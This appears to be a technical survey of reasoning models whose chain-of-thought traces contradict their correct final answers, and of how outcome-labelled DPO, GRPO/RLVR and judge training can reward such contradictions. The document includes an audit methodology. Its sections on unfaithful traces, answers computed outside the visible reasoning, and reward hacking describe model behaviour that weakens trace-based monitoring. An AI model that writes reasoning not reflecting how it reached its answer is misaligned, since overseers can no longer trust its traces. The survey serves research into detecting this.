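# Right answers reached through self-contradicting reasoning in preference data and reinforcement learning labelled by outcome

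## Outcome labels and the reasoning they leave unchecked

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the trace or chain of thought, before giving a final answer, usually in a marked place such as a box. Many of the pipelines that train these models compare the final answer with a reference and ignore the trace. The trace and the answer agree most of the time, but not always. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a trace that derives X = −11, followed by a boxed answer of 10. The response earns full reward because the reference answer is 10.

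An outcome label is a label or reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference. It is indirect evidence about the reasoning, assuming that good reasoning tends to end in right answers and bad reasoning in wrong ones. This is mostly true in mathematics. The X = −11 response is an exception, but it can't be detected from the label, because a response that derived 10 properly would get the same reward.

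### How a program checks an answer

A program has to find an answer before it can check it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had its model put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and asked for mathematical results in a fixed format such as a box. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the checking program, or verifier, as extracting a substring from the response, converting it to a standard form and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference. In the example above, the verifier takes "10" from the box, finds that it equals the reference "10" and returns a reward of 1 without checking the −11.

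Verifiers also misjudge answers. Xin found that a trailing full stop or newline could make some common verifier configurations reject a correct answer, and that one checker accepted 10,001 where the reference was 10,000 because its tolerance grew with the size of the number. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds that hand-written rules struggle when the same quantity appears in different units. Better parsing can fix these errors, but it doesn't help with the −11 case, where the verifier worked as designed because the correct answer is 10. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that treating final-answer correctness as the target is a choice. If the designer wanted valid reasoning, a correct answer reached by flawed steps counts as a false positive.

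### Where outcome labels enter training

Outcome labels can be used to build preference pairs, in which one of two responses to the same prompt is marked chosen and the other rejected. For reasoning problems, an answer key can determine which is which. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to sample 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then built ten pairs per problem, each with a chosen solution that reached the right answer and a rejected one that did not. They assume a way to score the final answer but none to score the steps. After four rounds, the model's accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%, which partly explains why people build pairs this way. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, uses the same rule for whole solutions. *Q-Reflector* (2026) also uses it, for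 a task in which a model judges an action in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after it. That paper includes a warning that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

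$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference copy, so $h(y)$ measures how much training has changed the log-probability of response $y$. The symbol $\sigma$ denotes the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to the reference. Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

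$y_w$ is the entire response, including the trace. If the X = −11 response is labelled correct, the loss favours the derivation of −11 along with the final answer of 10. Pang and colleagues add a term that directly trains the model to reproduce the whole chosen response, again including the trace.

A good part of what a model learns from a preference pair seems to come from the text of the responses rather than the correctness label, so it matters what the chosen text contains. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports DPO runs on mathematics pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong answers, including the one it calls conventional, in which a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one. Every combination improved the model, even the one that preferred a wrong answer to a right one, and only 1.1 points separated the best from the worst.

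In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers a question and a program checks the final answer to set the reward, so no preference pairs are needed. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the learned reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a verification function. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, commonly with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model produces several rollouts (complete responses, each with its trace and answer) for one question. DeepSeek-AI used 16 per question. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group average, then makes the better-than-average rollouts more likely and the others less likely. Because the adjustment applies to the whole rollout, every token in a correct solution receives the same reinforcement,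 whether or not it helped, as Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) note in *VeriGate*.

Outcome labels also train judges. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a comparison of two responses and then names the better one, and developers use it on tasks such as role-play that no program can check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the mainstream way of training one: the judge earns a reward if it names the response that humans preferred, and the written comparison earns nothing either way. With only two possible answers, a judge that guesses at random is right half the time. (A random guess at the value of X would almost never be right.)

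In their example, a judge compares two short accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. The human annotator preferred account A because B got the history wrong. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and chose A for its better structure. It was rewarded because its choice matched the annotator's, and it would have earned the same reward if it had praised B throughout and then chosen A.

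### Why pipelines label only the answer

The obvious reason to label only outcomes is that it takes less work. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a final answer provides one to four tokens of supervision per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. Labelling individual steps can take even more work, because the labeller has to understand the problem well enough to find the mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step labels for difficult mathematics, took more than 500 hours of human labour.

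An answer key is also more objective than a reader's opinion of an argument. *ConsensusBench* (2026) credits outcome rewards with low noise, easy scaling and strong resistance to reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better). The claim about noise needs some qualification. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject a fair number of correct answers, but that the answers they accept are right at least 99% of the time. The label on an accepted response is therefore about as trustworthy as training labels get as evidence that the answer is correct.

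Process reward models, which score each step of a trace, have a worse record. They need labels for the steps, and a common automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, rates a step by how often continuations from that point reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds significant noise in labels made this way. Because the labels still depend on final answers, a bad step that the model later recovers from can be rated highly. Agrawal and colleagues found that a process reward model's scores separated right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on an easier benchmark, but many correct solutions to harder problems scored low. When they trained directly on aggregated step scores, the scores rose but the rate of correct answers stayed flat. DeepSeek-AI had already avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking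 in large training runs and the resources needed to retrain the reward model.

Graders have since improved but still make errors. *Hard2Verify* reported that one leading open process reward model scored 78.3 on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on the paper's harder problems. A year later, *LeanPRM* (2026) tested four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the steps of mathematical proofs. The models labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs. This is a strict measure, because a single wrong label makes the whole proof count as a failure.

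All of these are failures to judge whether a step is valid, which requires mathematics. The case against grading steps is much weaker when applied to checking that the trace and the answer agree, because no mathematics is needed to see that −11 is not 10. In some settings a simple rule can check this. *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026) trains a model that reads pathology images, reports its counts in a structured form and then answers a question about them. A program computes what the model's counts imply and rewards an answer that matches, in addition to the reward for a correct answer. Most traces are free prose, however, which such a rule can't parse.

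### How the practice took hold

The practice of keeping whatever reasoning reaches the right answer is older than the term RLVR. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write rationales for a set of questions, fine-tuned it on the rationales that ended in the correct answer, and repeated the process. One contribution they claimed was that nobody had to check whether the new rationales were correct. One of their datasets had five answer choices per question, so a rationale attached to a random guess would have passed the filter one time in five.

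Later that year Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K to compare outcome feedback with process feedback, which is feedback on the reasoning steps. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, against 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. But among correctly answered problems, human annotators found a mistaken step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. The annotators disagreed often enough that the size of this gap is uncertain. The team also expected mathematics to be a favourable case for outcome feedback, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas in other fields a bad process can raise the score.

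By January 2025, DeepSeek-AI had trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags. The company deliberately left the reasoning itself unconstrained, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and others adopted the method.

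### Three faults that an outcome label cannot tell apart

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse three different faults, partly because the word "faithful" is used for more than one of them. Jia and colleagues call the X = −11 trace unfaithful because it conflicts with the answer. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a faithful trace is one that follows the true values of a program's variables step by step.

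A **contradiction** is a trace whose own conclusion differs from the final answer given with it. A careful reader can find one without knowing the correct answer. If the reference answer is right and the final answer matches it, the trace's conclusion is wrong, so the trace contains an error somewhere. An **unsupported answer** follows a trace that reaches no conclusion or offers no evidence for the answer. *CORA* (2026) counts both as inconsistent.

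**Flawed reasoning that agrees with its answer** is harder to catch. Uesato and colleagues print a trace for a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculates 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. The answer is correct and follows from the trace, so a check for agreement between them would pass this response. Finding the fault takes a grader that understands the problem, and the evidence above on such graders is mixed.

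The last fault is **a coherent trace that did not produce the answer**. Zelikman and colleagues created such traces deliberately in STaR. When the model failed a question, they showed it the correct answer, had it write a rationale leading there, and removed the hint before training, as though the model had worked the answer out unaided. Every step of such a rationale can be sound and consistent with the answer, even though the model had the answer before it wrote the rationale. Something similar may happen without a hint. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which may take place inside the network. Detecting this fault requires an experiment on the model, such as altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, because the text alone does not reveal it.

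A dataset with no contradictions could therefore still be full of wrong arguments, or of arguments written to fit an answer the model already had.

### What an auditor has to do

An auditor looking for contradictions in a dataset or a training run would do well to start by working out how the training update lets a reward for "10" strengthen the text that derived −11. The auditor then needs a definition of contradiction strict enough that two people would mark the same traces, and a way to check traces in bulk. The checker could be a prompted language model, an entailment classifier (a small model that decides whether one text follows from another), or a test in which a model answers the question again from the trace alone. With a working checker, the auditor can count contradictions in reinforcement learning rollouts, preference pairs and the output of trained judges, and compare the counts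 with published ones. The auditor can then decide whether to filter the data or reward consistency during training, and how far anyone who monitors the model by reading its traces can still rely on them.

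## How a label on the answer comes to reward a contradiction

GRPO expresses its comparison between a rollout and the group average as a number called the advantage. If the rollouts for a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push.

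### One contradiction in a group of eight

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for the question whose correct answer is X = 10, and four of them give that answer. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one has −1. Three of the correct rollouts derive 10 properly. The fourth derives −11 but boxes 10, so it also gets an advantage of +1.

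Now suppose that one of the wrong rollouts contains the same faulty derivation but boxes −11, the answer it derived, and so has an advantage of −1. Because the two traces are identical, the +1 and the −1 roughly cancel over the derivation, leaving the effect on the answer. The update makes the model more likely to box 10 and less likely to box −11 after deriving −11, so on this question it trains the model to contradict itself.

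If only one of the eight answers to a harder question is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the general form in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*. With $k$ correct answers out of $N$, a correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$.

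| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

GRPO reinforces a lucky answer most strongly on questions the model usually gets wrong. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. A lone success still gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a success in the balanced group.

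Shen and colleagues also measure how much one lucky response distorts the whole group, by comparing the actual advantages with those the group would have had if that response had received zero reward and adding up the sizes of the differences. By their formula, the total is about 5.29 when the lucky response is the only success and 3.55 when it is one of four, so the distortion is about 50% larger in the first case. The paper reports 5.31 and 3.32, which do not follow from the formula. When the only success is lucky, the whole update is a mistake, because a grader that read the trace would have given all eight rollouts zero, leaving GRPO no learning signal.

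### How many correct answers are lucky

Let $s$ be the probability that the model reasons soundly, and assume that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer. Let $g$ be the probability that unsound reasoning hits the right answer anyway. The share of correct answers that are lucky is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

| Chance of sound reasoning, $s$ | Two options ($g$ = 0.5) | Four options ($g$ = 0.25) | Open answer ($g$ = 0.01) |
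|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 69% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 3% | 0.1% |

The share of correct answers that are lucky depends heavily on the number of possible answers. If a model reasons soundly 30% of the time, more than half of its correct answers to two-option questions are lucky, but only one in fifty is lucky when an unsound trace has a 1% chance of success. Hard questions compound the problem in the previous table, because more of the successes are lucky and each success gets a larger advantage. The formula also applies to the chosen side of preference pairs if an answer key decides which responses can be chosen.

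Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, derive an expression of the same form for multiple-choice questions about images. They assume that each question has exactly one correct line of reasoning, that every line of reasoning ends at one of the options, and that the correct line always ends at the correct option. Most problems have several valid derivations, but the formula holds without the assumption that there is only one. It does depend on sound reasoning leading reliably to the right answer, which they tested. For each of six benchmarks, they took 100 responses with correct reasoning, removed the final answer and had the model finish each response four more times. The average number of different answers per question was 1.0 or 1.1. This is a fairly easy test, because the responses had originally ended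 correctly and only the closing line was missing.

Some evidence suggests that a small answer space makes training less effective. On the geometry dataset Geometry3K, the same team found that training on multiple-choice questions improved accuracy by 5.6%, against 12.0% for open-ended questions. The team attributes the difference to lucky guesses. Part of the gap could also arise because a model that can guess among options starts from a higher score and has less room to improve.

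Wang and colleagues, in their work on training judges, argue that flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer when there are few possible answers. They found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but many correct verdicts with flawed critiques when models chose between two responses. They note that developers of mathematics datasets often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions. The same can't be done for a judge that has to name the better of two responses, because it will always have two options.

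The formula gives only an upper bound on contradictions. A contradiction with a right answer always counts as lucky, because its trace reached a wrong conclusion. But a lucky answer can also follow from a trace that is wrong but coherent, like the face-mask solution that multiplied by two days in a day. The correct-but-inconsistent rate, measured over all responses, is at most $(1-s)g$. For $s$ = 0.3, that bound is 35% with two options, 17.5% with four and 0.7% for the open answer. A model that has learned which options tend to be right could have a $g$ above one over the number of options, which would raise the bound.

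### Why an answer can depart from its trace

It may seem odd that a model would derive −11 and then write 10. A language model generates text one token at a time, so a response to question $q$ with trace $c$ and answer $a$ has probability

$$\pi(c, a \mid q) = \pi(c \mid q)\;\pi(a \mid q, c)$$

The model samples the answer from $\pi(a \mid q, c)$, which depends on both the question $q$ and the trace $c$. This step does not force the answer to match the trace's conclusion. If the question has options, the model may already favor one of them. It may also rely on internal computation that never appeared in the trace, such as recalling the answer to a familiar problem.

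Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, measured how much the outcome varies once the trace is fixed. They sampled four continuations from each trace, using a 3-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.0. On mathematics problems, the best and worst of the four rewards differed by 0.466 on average. The rewards are 0 or 1, so about 47% of the traces led to both right and wrong answers.

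That number overstates how often the answer disagrees with a finished argument. In the mathematics task, only the opening analysis was fixed. Each continuation included further working as well as the answer, so many of the differences could come from mistakes in the new working. In object detection, the model resampled only the answer, and the average difference was still 0.297 on a scale from 0 to 1. But those answers are coordinates, and a trace can describe an object correctly without specifying its coordinates, so the answers can differ without contradicting the trace.

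The measurement does show that a single answer is weak evidence of how good its trace is. Standard GRPO samples one answer per trace and applies the resulting advantage to both the trace and the answer. In two vision tasks, the same team sampled four answers per trace and calculated each trace's advantage from its average reward. About a quarter of the answers had an advantage of the opposite sign to their trace's. If one of those answers had been the only sample, it would have pushed its trace in the wrong direction.

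### The argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

GRPO rewards unsound reasoning when the answer is right, but it also penalises the many wrong answers that such reasoning produces. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that these penalties outweigh the rewards, and that rewarding answers alone therefore still improves the reasoning.

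Their proof is short. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, $\beta$ the probability after an incorrect one, and $p$ the share of traces that are correct. The mean reward in a large group is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting this mean from the average reward of each kind of trace and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the expected advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct trace}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect trace}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

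Correct traces gain probability and incorrect ones lose it if $\alpha > \beta$ (the Logic Prior assumption) and the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

This is compatible with the arithmetic for the group of eight. The lucky-answer formula is the case where $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = g$ and $p = s$. With $s$ = 0.3 and four options, a sound trace has an expected advantage of +1.05. A lucky unsound trace also gets +1.05, but three in four unsound traces reach a wrong answer and get −0.95, so unsound traces average −0.45. GRPO reinforces each lucky contradiction it samples while making unsound reasoning less common overall.

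Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same condition in a different way. They group responses into recurring modes of solution and study how GRPO shifts probability among them when the verifier makes mistakes. The result depends on $J$, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If $J$ is positive, bad modes, meaning those that give wrong answers, eventually disappear. The verifier's mistakes only slow this down, with training taking about twice as long at $J$ = 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. If bad modes are instead defined as those with unsound reasoning, $J$ is $\alpha - \beta$.

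To test their claim on real models, Wen and colleagues had to address a finding about Pass@K, a common measure of ability that gives the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is right. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models at Pass@1, but the base models often catch up as $K$ grows. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes at large $K$ were guesses. That is plausible for the AIME competition, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of at least one hit in 1,024 attempts.

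They therefore defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its trace are correct. If $G$ samples include $D$ such responses,

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \bigg/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Ordinary Pass@K has the same form, with the number of correct answers in place of $D$. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each trace three times, and the team checked some of its judgments by hand. In one AIME problem about a rhombus inscribed in a hyperbola, the base model assumed the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals on the curve, although the problem places it at the origin. The model still got the correct answer, 480.

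On AIME 2024 and 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model in CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a physics-heavy one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's traces before RLVR had no clear gain in mathematics at large $K$, even in CoT-Pass@K. When the team repeated the training run, the share of correct answers that had correct traces rose from the early steps.

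This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning in competition mathematics. It is weaker evidence about contradictions, because the judge looked for any error in the reasoning. The rhombus trace, for example, may well have been consistent with its answer.

### Where the argument weakens

The effect the theorem predicts depends on the gap $\alpha - \beta$, which shrinks when there are fewer possible answers. If sound reasoning always succeeds and unsound reasoning guesses at random, the gap is 0.75 with four options and 0.5 with two, compared with 0.99 for the open answer in the table. At $s$ = 0.3, the expected advantage of a sound trace falls from 1.50 for the open answer to 0.73 with two options. The advantage could fall much further in preference judging, where a sound critique can disagree with the annotator's choice. If sound critiques matched the label 70% of the time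 and unsound ones 50%, the gap would be 0.2. Wen and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with integer answers, where $\beta$ is small and the predicted effect is most likely to appear. They did not test the theorem on two-option questions.

A more serious limitation, at least for contradictions, is that $\beta$ is an average over all incorrect traces. GRPO reinforces any recurring habit whose success rate is above the group's mean reward, and some unsound habits may succeed often. For example, a model might reason soundly in 30% of its traces and guess among four options in 60%. In the other 10%, it writes a faulty derivation, ignores it and gives an answer it worked out internally, which is right 90% of the time. The mean reward is 0.54, and the expected advantage is +0.92 for sound traces, −0.58 for guesses and +0.72 for the contradictions. GRPO therefore makes these contradictions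 more common, even though incorrect traces succeed only 34% of the time on average, which satisfies the Logic Prior assumption.

In this example, the contradictions would start to decline once the mean reward passed 0.9. If the internal answers were always right, the contradictions might never decline, since the verifier would reward them as much as sound reasoning. Rad and colleagues found that among modes the verifier accepts, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start. A reliable habit of ignoring one's own derivation could therefore even displace sound reasoning in the traces. Their result that bad modes disappear doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all bad modes have the same false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues warn more generally that traces with correct answers may contain biases and false beliefs from pretraining, which training would then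 reinforce.

Under this theory, contradictions that come from guessing should become rarer, though slowly if there are few answer options, while those that come from reliable computation outside the trace may persist or become more common. The second kind is worse for anyone who reads traces to find out how a model reached its answer.

Experiments with faulty rewards only partly test this. Shen and colleagues modelled lucky answers as random noise, with each reward equally likely to be flipped in either direction. When they flipped 10% of rewards, GRPO learned more slowly, and at 20% it showed no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, 20% noise leaves $J$ at 0.6 and should only slow training. That may still be what happened, since 100 steps may be too few to tell very slow learning from none. Symmetric noise is also a poor model of luck in multiple-choice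 questions, where the resampling test by Wang, Xu and colleagues suggests that unsound reasoning often gets a right answer but sound reasoning rarely gets a wrong one.

A habit of contradiction also recurs, so it doesn't average out the way random label flips do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied recurring errors in programming tasks, where a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Over 400 steps of GRPO, the share of rewards going to such programs stayed flat in two families of small models and declined in a third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. If contradictions behave similarly, training should preserve those the model already writes. But the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the errors were in programs rather than reasoning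 traces.

Other patterns of error did more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that wrongly accept responses showing a particular behaviour. It reports that the effect depended mainly on how often the behaviour appeared before training and how strongly it correlated with correct answers. For contradictions, these correspond to how often the starting model contradicts itself and how often its answer is right when it does. An auditor can measure both before training.

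Even where the theorem holds, the training pressure it describes stops when all eight rollouts reach the right answer, because each then has an advantage of zero, whatever its trace contains. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time after 400 steps, but on the median question their judge accepted only about 70% of the traces behind those correct answers. They point out that a reward based only on answers may no longer be able to correct the rest.

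## Deciding what counts as a contradiction

To measure how often a model contradicts itself, an auditor needs a rule for what to count. Published rules differ enough to change the measured rate severalfold. Most start by sorting responses into four groups, according to whether the final answer is correct and whether the trace supports it.

### The four cells and what each signal rewards

An outcome label depends only on the first question. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used both to train models on multiple-choice exams in law and medicine. A correct answer earned one point, and a trace that did not support the answer lost one. The table shows these rewards for the question whose correct answer is X = 10, leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting.

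| Cell | Example | Outcome label | Consistency penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | Derives 10, answers 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct but inconsistent | Derives −11, answers 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong but consistent | Derives −11, answers −11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | Derives 10, answers −11 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The outcome label is the same for the first two rows, whether it sets a reward or picks the chosen response in a preference pair. A consistency penalty alone would be no better, since a model could avoid it by always deriving and answering −11. The sum ranks the first row highest, but it gives a right answer reached through a contradiction the same score as a wrong answer reached consistently.

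The last cell also includes responses where the trace and the answer are wrong in different ways. In the example shown, though, the derivation is sound, and the outcome label penalises it along with the wrong answer. Sound reasoning with a wrong answer can be more common than the reverse. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classed 18.4% of a video model's responses on one benchmark as correct reasoning with a wrong answer and only 2.5% as wrong reasoning with a correct answer.

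### Categories of contradiction

Lin and colleagues sort inconsistent responses into three categories. Suppose the question is which metal is liquid at room temperature, and the options are (A) iron, (B) mercury, (C) copper and (D) tin. The following three responses all answer B, so each earns the full outcome reward.

- Over-exclusion: the trace rules out every option, and the answer is one of them. For example, the trace says that iron, copper and tin are solid, and that mercury is solid too because it melts at 39 °C. (It melts at −39 °C.)
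- Over-selection: the trace accepts several options, and the answer includes only some of them. Here the trace says that mercury and tin are both liquid.
- Dissociated answer: the trace settles on one option, and the answer is an unrelated one. Here the trace concludes that the metal is copper.

Over-selection is a contradiction when a question can have several correct options, as the law questions in *CLARITY* can. An answer that leaves out an option accepted in the trace then conflicts with the trace. If only one option can be correct, a trace with two accepted options doesn't reach a single answer, so "unsupported" is the better label.

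Liu, Sanyal and colleagues introduced the term "self-contradictory reasoning" in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023), a study of how models such as GPT-3.5 resolve pronouns. Their three types, two of which have subcategories, are mainly of historical interest. The examples below are for the sentence "The nurse thanked the plumber because he had fixed the sink", where "he" is the plumber.

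| Type | Category | Invented reasoning | Answer | Closest fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct reasoning, wrong answer | Evidence missing | The nurse did the thanking, so "he" is the nurse. | Nurse | Flawed reasoning |
| 1 | Incomplete reasoning | Someone had fixed the sink, and the nurse was grateful. | Nurse | Unsupported answer |
| 2. Wrong reasoning, correct answer | Questionable cause | Most plumbers are men, so "he" is the plumber. | Plumber | Flawed reasoning |
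| 2 | Begging the question | "He" means the plumber, so "he" is the plumber. | Plumber | Flawed reasoning |
| 2 | Wrong context knowledge | The plumber is the only person in the sentence. | Plumber | Flawed reasoning |
| 3. Reasoning that contradicts itself | None | The plumber fixed the sink. The nurse was grateful, so the nurse fixed it. | Nurse | Flawed reasoning |

Type 1 also covers plain contradictions, such as reasoning that points to the plumber paired with the answer "nurse". But Type 2 includes any flawed reasoning with a right answer, even if the two agree, which makes the rates much higher. On 353 sentences that go against gender stereotypes, Liu and colleagues marked 129 of GPT-3.5's responses (37%) as self-contradictory. About 72% of those were Type 2, and without them the rate falls to about 10%. The model also gave its answer before its reasoning in this test, so the text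 was a later explanation rather than a reasoning trace.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this confusion by checking separately whether each trace contains false premises and whether its conclusion follows from the premises it states. An auditor should also check these separately.

### Rules for borderline cases

**Revised conclusions.** Long traces often contain one conclusion, then a correction and a different conclusion. The auditor should compare the final answer with the last conclusion, as *Video-R2* (2025) does when it extracts an answer from a trace. Jia and colleagues found that their judge sometimes relied on an early provisional answer and flagged a response that human readers considered consistent.

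*RFEval* (2026) uses a stricter rule, accepting a change of position only if the text identifies the premise or step that justifies it. That seems too strict for changes within the trace. If the model switches from B to C without explanation and then answers C, the reasoning is flawed but the answer doesn't contradict it. The rule works better for changes made after the trace's last conclusion. Such a change counts as a revision if the response gives a reason for it, and as a contradiction otherwise.

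Such late changes are common in models that write an explanation between their thinking section and their final answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this explanation often includes new computation, which can depart from the conclusion of the thinking section. An auditor of training data should count the explanation as part of the trace, because the model wrote it before answering. If a monitor will read only the thinking section, the auditor should also report the rate for that section alone. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions only in the response shown to the user, so its rates exclude those in the thinking section.

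A hedged preference is still a conclusion, so "probably B" supports the answer B and contradicts the answer C. A trace that leaves two options open has no conclusion, so whichever option the model then picks is unsupported. In an example from *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a model estimates the share of the world's population living in poorer countries. Its trace contains two possible answers, 40% and 55%, and a statement that more data is necessary.

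Human readers also find these cases hard. In a pilot for *VIDEOP2R* (2025), annotators extracted the answer from 400 traces and agreed 95% of the time. Most of their disagreements were over traces with unclear reasoning where the model seemed to be guessing.

How an auditor counts traces without a conclusion can affect the inconsistency rate more than any other choice. *CORA* counts them as inconsistent and reports a rate of 100% for the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL-2B on a benchmark of visual puzzles, although 51.1% of the model's answers were correct. According to the judging prompt for these puzzles, traces are often short and may never name an option, so many of those counted as inconsistent probably just lack a conclusion. Jia and colleagues have their judge abstain when the model gives no valid answer, and they leave abstentions out of the inconsistency rate. If an auditor applied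 the same rule to missing conclusions, Qwen2-VL-2B's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The same paper gives two very different inconsistency rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on the MathVision benchmark. The rate is 15.8% in the main results, but the two inconsistent cells in a later breakdown add up to 60.7%. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The 15.8% can't be a share of all responses, because 84.2% of them would then be consistent. The paper reports that 27.2% of consistent responses were correct, so at least 22.9% of all responses would have to be correct, and only 13.0% were. The main results may leave out responses with a missing conclusion or answer, which could explain the gap.

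The safest rule is to label traces without a conclusion "unsupported" and report them next to contradictions, so that anyone who prefers a different definition can recalculate the rate. "Cannot be determined" counts as a conclusion if the question allows it. *VeriLogic* (2026), for example, checks a verdict of "Unknown" against the final answer like any other verdict. The auditor should record missing final answers separately, as *MM-THEBench* (2026) does, but keep those responses in the total.

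**Equivalent forms and units.** "Twelve" and "12" are the same answer, and so are 0.5 m and 50 cm. A missing unit shouldn't matter unless it leaves the value unclear. But 0.5 m and 5 cm are different values, even if the model was only trying to convert one into the other. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that calculate correctly and then choose the wrong option because of a decimal or unit error, which counts as a contradiction.

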